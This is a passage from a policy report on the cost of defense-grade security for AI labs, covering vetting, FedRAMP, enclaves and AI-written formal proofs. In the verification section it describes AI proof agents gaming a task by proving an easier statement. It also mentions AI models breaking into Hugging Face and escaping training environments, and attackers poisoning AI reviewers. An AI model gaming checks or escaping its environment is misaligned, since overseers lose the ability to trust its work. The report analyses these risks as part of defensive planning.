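so a 55% larger backlog eventually means a 55% longer wait unless investigators complete more cases each day.

Agencies avoid much of the delay by letting people start work after a preliminary check, while the full investigation continues. The Performance Accountability Council estimates from incomplete data that about 80% of workers begin this way. Because this makes vetting less strict, it would suit a lab's ordinary staff better than the people who safeguard its model weights.

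### Approving cloud software

Until recently, FedRAMP, the US approval program for cloud services, looked like a clear case of accumulated rules. By mid-2024 it had authorized fewer than 350 services in ten years, at a recent rate of under 50 a year, and more than 75 were waiting for review (FedRAMP, 2025). The process usually took a well-prepared company 12 to 18 months and could cost more than $1 million up front, according to WorkOS's *What it takes to get FedRAMP authorized*.

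The program announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x in March 2025. Under the new route, companies show they meet the rules mostly through automated checks instead of long documents. They also no longer need a federal agency to sponsor them, as FedTech's *FedRamp 20x Opens the Door to Fast Access to Secure Services* (2026) explains.

FedRAMP then completed 144 approvals in fiscal 2025, about three times its earlier rate, and cleared the backlog. The time for an authorization fell from more than a year to about five weeks, according to GovWhitePapers, even though the program lost 50 staff and roughly half its budget.

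Automation can't explain all of this. The first 20x pilot had produced only 12 authorizations by the end of that fiscal year, at most one in 12 of the total. The rest went through the older process, so most of the increase must have come from changes in how the program handled ordinary applications. The five-week figure appears to cover only the government's review, not the months a company spends preparing.

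The pilot was also faster for companies. WorkOS reports that some finished in as little as three months. But the participants were volunteers seeking approval for the least sensitive uses, and 14 of the 26 submissions had not yet succeeded when the first phase ended. Secureframe's *FedRAMP 20x* reports that by late 2026, 20x had become a formal route with its first regular certifications, but the results needed to judge it for highly sensitive systems don't exist yet.

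Whether 20x costs less is harder to tell. Most published cost comparisons come from companies that sell compliance services, and they give estimates instead of audited spending. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* found that companies had to involve their engineers heavily, so part of the cost may have moved from consultants and paperwork to engineering. Submissions ranged from "extremely high quality implementations to those that are terribly confusing", and a confusing one takes up a reviewer's time even if its checks are automated.

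### Which costs tend to fall

The most lasting savings came from work that engineers could do once and machines could then repeat, such as programming a browser to resume a session or a compiler to reject a dangerous line of code. Background investigators, by contrast, have to start afresh with every applicant. Guarding is even harder to speed up, because keeping two people in a secure room at all times takes the same number of hours however experienced they are. Costs can also rise as rules accumulate. The US government's spending on classification almost doubled between 2009 and 2017.

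However, automating a protection doesn't always reduce its overhead, as the processor flaws show. JavaScript's protections run automatically, but the share of computing time they use barely changed over several generations of chips. Engineers could remove Meltdown because they knew exactly which processor flaw caused it. Spectre exploits the guessing that makes processors fast, so removing it would mean giving up some of that speed. Overhead therefore falls most reliably when engineers can specify the problem precisely and fix its cause. They have had some success of this kind with confidential computing on accelerators, mostly by improving the software.

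The processes that rely on people also have exceptions. Clearance investigations got much faster between their peak and 2020, and FedRAMP tripled its output, partly by dropping a requirement and clearing a queue. Organizations can make such gains quickly but can also lose them quickly, as clearance investigators did by 2024. Automated checks don't slow down because more people apply or an experienced colleague leaves.

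Six cases are too few to prove a rule, and web encryption is well known partly because it succeeded. Browser makers and chip companies could also spread the cost of improving it over billions of users, whereas only a handful of labs would buy racks with 100 decibels of shielding. The cost of security measures that banks and cloud companies also buy should therefore fall faster than the cost of those that only labs and intelligence agencies need.

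If the pattern holds, the part of the burden that people carry sets a floor:

remaining burden = human share + machine share × fraction of machine cost left

The table assumes that the machine cost halves three times and the human cost stays the same.

| Machine share today | Burden left, compared with today | Human share of what is left |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 56% | 89% |
| 80% | 30% | 67% |

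These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that once encryption adds little overhead, a lab gains more from finding ways to do without a human check than from making encryption faster.

### The attackers improve too

A given level of protection can get cheaper while the level a lab needs keeps rising. Gmail's 1% figure from 2010 depended on 1,024-bit RSA keys, and most large sites then preferred the RC4 cipher. Browsers later rejected both as too weak. Doubling the length of an RSA key makes the server do about eight times as much computation, according to Jang and colleagues' arithmetic. Even if RSA had accounted for all of Gmail's 1%, longer keys would have raised the total to only about 8% on the same machines. In this case, the savings were large enough to offset the added computation for stronger protection.

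Whether a lab's security bill rises or falls depends on how quickly protection gets cheaper and how much more of it the lab needs each year. If the cost of a fixed level of security falls by 20% a year, and stronger attackers force a lab to add 15% more protection each year, its bill falls by 8% a year and is about a third lower after five years. If the lab has to add 30% a year instead, its bill rises by 4% a year and is about a fifth higher after five years. At 25%, the bill stays the same. Nobody has measured either rate for defense-grade security.

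Confidential computing already has this problem. In November 2026, The Hacker News reported two attacks that let a malicious operator read data inside protected machines on AMD servers, which the protection is meant to prevent. One attack also let the operator fake the attestation report, which identifies the software a machine is running. AMD prepared fixes, but some were not due until December. A lab that had built its security case on attestation would have needed another layer of defense until the fixes arrived.

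The objection is weaker against defenses that remove a whole class of flaw. Even a better attacker can't exploit memory errors in code that has none. Attackers will turn to other weaknesses, and more than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities are now not memory errors. But a lab no longer has to watch for the classes of flaw it has eliminated.

SL5 is especially exposed to rising requirements, because RAND defines it by the attacker it should stop. The measures in the draft standard will probably get cheaper, at least where machines do the work. But if leading states get better at breaking in, a lab that follows the same measures ten years from now may no longer meet SL5.

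## Can preparation, better design and AI cut the burden for labs?

A lab can reduce the burden of its strictest security measures in three ways. Delaying them mainly saves research time, applying them to a smaller area saves both research time and construction money, and giving more of the work to AI mostly saves engineering effort.

### Preparing early and switching on late

The SL5 Task Force's plan to activate SL5 within six months of a decision works only if a lab finishes the slow jobs years ahead and leaves only the disruptive rules until the end. Thiergart and colleagues count secure buildings and chips among the slowest jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise starting early on staff screening and supplier checks, even for labs that might need only the third of their five levels within several years.

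Yonatan Cale, in *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, suggests preparations that researchers would barely notice. A lab could run extra network cables through a building and leave them unused. With employees' consent, it could record which websites they visit at work and find a substitute for each one, such as a downloaded copy of Wikipedia or, for some employees, a separate computer for social media. It could also try out a new office for people who like to work from home, because an air-gapped network would require them to work at a secure site. Most of these are toy examples, and nobody has measured what they save, but each one removes a problem that researchers would otherwise discover on the day the lab disconnects.

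Preparing for SL5 but delaying the full restrictions until they are needed could save a lot of research time. Suppose a lab turns out to need SL5 only for the last six months of a three-year period, and full restrictions slow research by 20%. Working under them for all three years would set the lab back 7.2 months. If preparation slows research by 2% for the first 30 months, the lab loses 0.6 months in that period and 1.2 months under full restrictions, or 1.8 months in total. Even if a chaotic switch added another month of delay, the lab would lose less than half as much time as under permanent restrictions. These inputs are illustrative, and the result depends on the lab needing SL5 for only a short time.

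Preparation costs money whether or not the lab ever switches on defense-grade security. A hardened data center can do ordinary work in the meantime, so the lab bears only the extra construction cost, about $170 million a year in the middle case for a one-gigawatt site. The lab also has to stay ready, for example by rescreening staff and updating the offline copies of engineers' tools.

Regular rehearsals would show whether the six-month promise is realistic. If 5% of researchers spent three months a year in the secure environment and worked a third more slowly there, the lab would lose about 0.4% of its output. That seems a small loss in return for finding out which tools are missing.

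### Building security in or adding it later

IAPS expects security to cost less when it is part of the original design, as do Guo and Tomlinson. That is plausible, but direct price comparisons for AI data centers are hard to find. The closest evidence is Holland & Knight's warning about the cost of upgrading old SCIFs.

Downtime could make retrofitting a data center especially expensive. Epoch AI puts the cost of one gigawatt at $8.5 billion a year. At that rate, closing 300 megawatts for an assumed six months would waste about $1.3 billion, or slightly less after savings on electricity. In the middle case, the extra construction for the same 300 megawatts would also cost $1.3 billion, so the closure would roughly double the bill. A lab could shorten the closure by retrofitting one hall at a time, or move some of its servers elsewhere.

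Labs replace their chips regularly, which gives them a chance to adopt more secure ones. A lab that replaces a fifth of its accelerators each year could equip 30% of a site with a new, more secure generation in 18 months without replacing any chip early. But 18 months is three times the task force's activation period, so the lab would have to start buying secure chips before it knew whether it needed them.

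Some existing buildings may still be worth converting. Nevo proposes a feasibility study to check whether government and commercial facilities could be retrofitted, which suggests that the question is still open. Meanwhile, a lab planning a new site could leave room for interlocking doors, shielding and separate power conditioning. The empty space would cost far less than moving racks and cables later.

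### Does an unused option protect anyone?

Nevo argues that developing the tools for SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress, because a lab can leave them switched off. But tools that are switched off do little to stop theft. If a state steals the weights in March, switching on SL5 in April will not get them back. A spy who joined the lab before SL5 was switched on may also pass the later screening, and sabotaged hardware may already be installed.

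Preparation therefore protects a lab only if the lab switches on SL5 in time, and it may not be able to. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues aim for readiness by 2028 or 2029, but they also cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. If automated researchers arrive in 2028 and readiness comes in 2029, a lab could reach the stage that SL5 is meant for a year before it can switch SL5 on.

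The six-month switch is also a dangerous period. If the yearly chance of theft is 24%, the chance over six months is about 13%. If the lab's progress leads a state to make the theft a top priority, and the yearly chance rises to 60%, the six-month chance is about 37%. An attacker who sees the lab preparing to tighten security might also act sooner.

An emergency facility is better partly used than idle. Nevo wants pilot facilities to run sensitive work for government clients from the start, while staying available as emergency shelters for models that prove critical once trained. The facilities would then have trained guards and tested equipment when a lab needed them, and the government work would cover part of their cost.

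Some preparation also improves security immediately. Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Moving them into data centers is a necessary step toward an enclave, and it also makes them harder to steal in the meantime. A lab that starts with the preparations that add the most protection right away gets some benefit even if it never switches on SL5.

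### Protecting less, but better

The draft standard applies its strictest rules to the weight enclaves and lets researchers work more freely in the wider SL5 network. A lab can also save on its buildings, because the subset of the ICD 705 rules it must follow depends on whether it wants only to stop theft of weights and encryption keys, or also to prevent sabotage, contain misaligned models and protect its algorithmic insights. The draft doesn't list which rules each choice would remove, so nobody can yet estimate the savings.

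The size of the enclave matters at least as much. Applying the middle uplift to 10% of a one-gigawatt site instead of 30% lowers the extra construction cost from $1.3 billion to about $0.4 billion. The real saving would be smaller, because a small enclave still needs its own entrances, guards and tested software.

The draft lets the lab choose which models go into the enclave, and that choice determines how small the enclave can be. If the lab includes only its newest model and moves older ones out as they lose value, 10% of its chips may be enough for research and internal use between major training runs. But if thousands of copies of that model are doing the lab's research, most of the chips may have to be inside. For an enclave covering 60% of the site, the same calculation gives $2.6 billion. The design would therefore cost more once AI does most of the research, which is when the task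 force expects labs to need it most.

RAND's purpose-built sites for running finished models take the same idea further, and RAND recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes now.

### Standards that labs can share

Labs could share enclave designs to avoid each paying for much of the same work. As an illustration, suppose five labs would each spend $500 million on design, testing and certification, and common designs could replace 60% of that. Each lab would pay $60 million for the shared part instead of $300 million, reducing its total to $260 million. A larger benefit may come from suppliers, because a chipmaker has more reason to add a security feature if every customer requests it in the same form.

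Such standards are only now being developed. The agenda of a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026) lists talks on an SL3 standard from RAND, a framework for AI data centers from NIST's own AI center, the task force's SL5 draft, and "AI705", an adaptation of ICD 705 to AI data centers. This matches the order that IAPS recommends, starting with current best practice and later adding the levels that stop state attackers. An SL3 standard would do little to reduce the cost of SL5 directly. But frontier labs are probably at or near SL3 now, so it would give them a common starting point and a way to show customers and insurers how secure they are.

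NIST's framework is incomplete. The draft by Guo and Tomlinson covers only the computing environment, meaning how people and programs reach the machines, run work on them and store data. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort. Those are mostly the parts that take longest to change, so a lab that starts building now has to guess what the finished framework will require.

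In the meantime, adapting an existing standard is quicker than writing a new one. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a think tank's analysis from February 2026, recommends this approach, and the SL5 draft takes it by adding to NIST's general catalogue of controls, which suppliers and auditors already know. But AI data centers differ from the systems that catalogue was written for. FAI warns that monitoring tools from ordinary office networks may not keep up with the amount of data that AI chips exchange, and that isolating a machine is more expensive because it wastes computing time.

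Sharing designs also creates a risk, because a state that finds one flaw may be able to enter every lab that built the same enclave. The draft already reduces this risk on a small scale by requiring encryption devices from two manufacturers on each link. Labs could similarly agree on what an enclave must achieve and how to test it, but use different products to build it.

### Insights are hard to lock up

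This approach is hard to apply to algorithmic insights because they are so widely spread. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that labs may not be able to rely on protecting "just a few crown jewels", and that completely isolating insights is extremely difficult and perhaps infeasible. A lab that wants to protect its insights also has to protect its weights, since access to the weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

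The least burdensome way to protect insights better is often to apply simple measures everywhere. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, former employees and tampered software packages as feasible routes even for amateurs. The measures at the first two levels, such as disk encryption, tighter access rights and proper exit procedures, impose little burden. At the third level, the constraints are noticeable but no stricter than those that defense contractors and other security-conscious companies already accept.

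Beyond that, good design offers few further savings. The fourth level adds shielded and soundproofed rooms, limits on international travel and reviews of what staff publish. A lab can apply these rules to fewer insights, but a researcher who knows even one protected secret has to follow them all day. A lab that secures its model weights to SL5 and its insights only to the third level would avoid much of the slowdown, but a determined state could still steal the methods it needs to train a similar model.

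### Proofs written by AI

AI's clearest success so far is in formal verification, which used to be one of the most expensive security measures. The main expense was the proof, which could be far longer than the program. The table's figures come from Donaldson's *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) and from *PROMISE* (2026). *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), which tested AI on the seL4 kernel, gives the same size for the seL4 project.

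| Project | Lines of program code | Lines of proof | Proof per line of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, an operating-system kernel | 8,700 | About 200,000, including libraries | 23 |
| CertiKOS, an operating-system kernel | Under 7,000 | Nearly 200,000 | About 29 |
| CompCert, a compiler | About 6,000 | 32,000 | About 5 |

Most earlier AI tools proved only 12% to 48% of the statements that researchers gave them, and *PROMISE* reports that coverage of mid-level statements about real systems often stayed below 30%. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) then reported complete success on a much harder collection. The researchers gave Claude Code, a general programming agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, one statement at a time from Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs whose parts run simultaneously and share memory. Without help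 from a human expert, the agent proved all 4,257 statements in the four core modules and all 217 in a set about the safety of Rust's standard libraries.

The agent writes a proof using any approach, and a small, trusted program, the kernel of the proof assistant Coq, checks every step. Nobody has to trust the agent, because the kernel rejects wrong proofs. If a proof is rejected, the agent receives the failing step and what remains to be shown, then tries again, up to 30 times.

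The result has limits that matter for a lab. People had already written the 4,257 statements and put them in a workable order, which is a large part of the intellectual work. A lab verifying a new program for its enclave would first have to decide what to prove. Iris has also been available since 2015, so the model may have seen human proofs of many of the statements during training. In a better test, Kan and colleagues had the agent prove 72 statements that nobody had yet translated into Lean, a newer proof language. It proved them all, though versions of them existed in the original language.

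AI may help even more with keeping proofs up to date. When the seL4 team added one feature to its kernel, redoing the proofs took about a person-year, according to Donaldson. Critics argued as early as 1979 that real programs change too often for proofs to keep up. If an agent can repair the proofs within days, a lab could keep improving its verified software instead of freezing it. This would remove one of the main drawbacks of sealed sites, though the lab would still have to test and approve each new version.

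If people's share of the work, mostly design and specification, makes up 20% of the cost of verified code, and AI does the rest for a tenth of its former cost, the total falls to 28% of what it was. At seL4's rate of about $400 per line, 100,000 lines would then cost $11 million instead of $40 million. But a billion lines would cost $112 billion, so a lab would still have to keep the critical software small. Proof length is another reason to keep it small. Donaldson cites a study suggesting that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement being proved, so a statement twice as long needs about four times as much proof.

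Donaldson is now working on Keystone, a project at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL that uses AI to build formally verified software for serving language models. A weight enclave needs this kind of software. The project has just started, so it is better evidence of what researchers now consider possible than of its cost.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the specification for an encryption program requires only the right output, a proof won't show whether the program's running time depends on the secret key. If it does, an attacker could work out the key by timing the program.

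Donaldson thinks writing a good specification is harder than some advocates of formal methods have claimed. AI can propose one, but the proof checker can't check whether it matches what the lab needs, so someone has to read it carefully. Without safeguards, an AI agent could also finish the job by proving something easier. Kan and colleagues' software guards against this by rejecting any edit that assumes the conclusion, leaves a gap in a proof, or drops or changes the statement to be proved.

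Mathematics has a simpler version of this problem. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* describes how an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with proofs that anyone can check in minutes, and contrasts this with engineering. The statement of a mathematical problem is usually short and well known, whereas a lab would need to describe its software, its hardware and everything an attacker might do to them. Even then, a proof would not rule out the bribery of a custodian.

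### Finding flaws and rewriting code

AI can also search for flaws in the huge amount of code that nobody will verify. OpenAI's models have used this ability to break into Hugging Face and, defensively, to find ways out of the company's own new training environments.

Finding many flaws is valuable but doesn't prove that none are left. Suppose a lab has found and fixed 90% of the exploitable flaws in its software, and a state's hackers independently discover ten of the original flaws. The chance that at least one of them still works is

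1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

If the lab has fixed 99%, the chance falls to about 10%. The lab does better if it searches first and attackers use similar AI, because they then tend to find the same flaws. It does worse if the state has methods nobody else knows, and RAND defines the SL5 attacker as having such methods.

Rewriting code can remove a class of flaws. Nevo wants the US defense research agency DARPA to extend its TRACTOR program, which aims to translate code from the older language C into Rust. Translating old code is harder than writing new code in Rust, as Google did for Android, because the translation has to do everything the old program did, including behavior nobody documented.

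If coding agents do the translating, checking becomes the main expense. One inexpensive method is to run the original and translated programs on millions of random inputs and compare the results. Donaldson, who spent a decade on random testing, describes it as extremely effective at finding real bugs in programs with millions of lines. But it can't guarantee that the two versions always agree, and a faithful translation copies any logical mistake or deliberate backdoor in the original. A lab would probably start with the programs that handle data from outside, where a memory error does the most damage.

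### AI on the other side

Attackers get the same AI tools. Guo and Tomlinson write that AI makes attacks cheaper and lets less skilled people carry them out. They report that the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first confirmed use in an attack has fallen sharply since 2018, though they put the fall at "more than 1,000" without giving a unit. Nevo expects attackers to adopt new AI tools faster than defenders, who have to evaluate and approve each tool before putting it into critical systems.

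That delay is longest in the most tightly controlled labs. If attackers can exploit a newly disclosed flaw within a day and the lab needs two weeks to test, sign and install the fix, the lab is exposed for 13 days. An air gap makes the flaw much harder to reach, so the lab may be able to accept the wait. But slow approval could make security worse in a partly hardened lab that is still connected to the internet.

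The AI helpers also need protection from code written to fool them and, Thiergart and colleagues warn, from attacks that corrupt a lab's programs and its training data together. A second AI reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 10% of planted flaws and their misses are independent, only 1% of the flaws get past both, but two copies of the same model may miss nearly the same 10%. Even a trustworthy assistant can leak information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a coding tool with access to the whole codebase might show researchers secrets from compartments they aren't allowed to enter.

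The benchmark for the fourth level therefore bans AI code assistants that don't run locally. Unlike most companies, a frontier lab can run its own model inside its network. But it would have to limit each copy to one compartment's code, which makes the copy less helpful, and set aside chips to run and monitor it. This makes AI labor a significant expense, though it is still cheap compared with scarce security engineers.

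Machine-checked proofs are the main exception. The checker rejects a false proof whether the model that wrote it made a mistake or was sabotaged, so the lab only has to protect the checker and the specification. This makes writing proofs the safest large security task to give to AI. Code review and approval are much riskier.

### Which costs should fall

The table shows which way each cost is likely to move for a fixed level of protection. Better attackers could raise the level a lab needs and cancel some of the savings. The confidence ratings are judgments about the direction of each change, not its size, because no one has measured the size in a hardened lab.

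| Cost | Expected change | Main reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research time lost before SL5 is needed | Large fall | The lab prepares early but leaves the strict rules off, and stays exposed in the meantime | High |
| Secure buildings | Fall | Smaller enclaves and no retrofitting, though each square foot costs the same | Medium |
| Designing and certifying enclaves | Fall | Labs share standards and some designs | Medium |
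| Security features in chips | Uncertain | Common requirements spread the design cost, but few buyers need protection against physical attack | Low |
| Confidential computing when running stable models | Fall | Tuned software already removes most of the loss | High |
| Confidential computing in training across many servers | Uncertain | Better hardware could help, but nobody has measured it at full scale | Low |
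| Proofs about small, critical programs | Large fall | AI writes the proofs and a simple program checks them | High |
| Finding flaws and rewriting old code | Fall per line | AI does more of the work, but people still have to check it | Medium |
| Approving research code for the enclave | Small fall | AI can screen the code, but it is also a target for attackers | Low |
| Monitoring | Rise | More AI agents produce more activity to watch | Medium |
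| Vetting | Little change | Investigators and officials still have to judge each person | Medium |
| Guards, escorts and two-person rules | No fall | The hours stay the same however experienced the staff are | High |
| Work lost to outbound limits and the single-site rule | Little change | Compression helps thieves too, and nobody has shown that long-distance links are safe | Medium |
| Work lost to compartmentalization | No fall | It protects insights by keeping colleagues from talking to one another | High |
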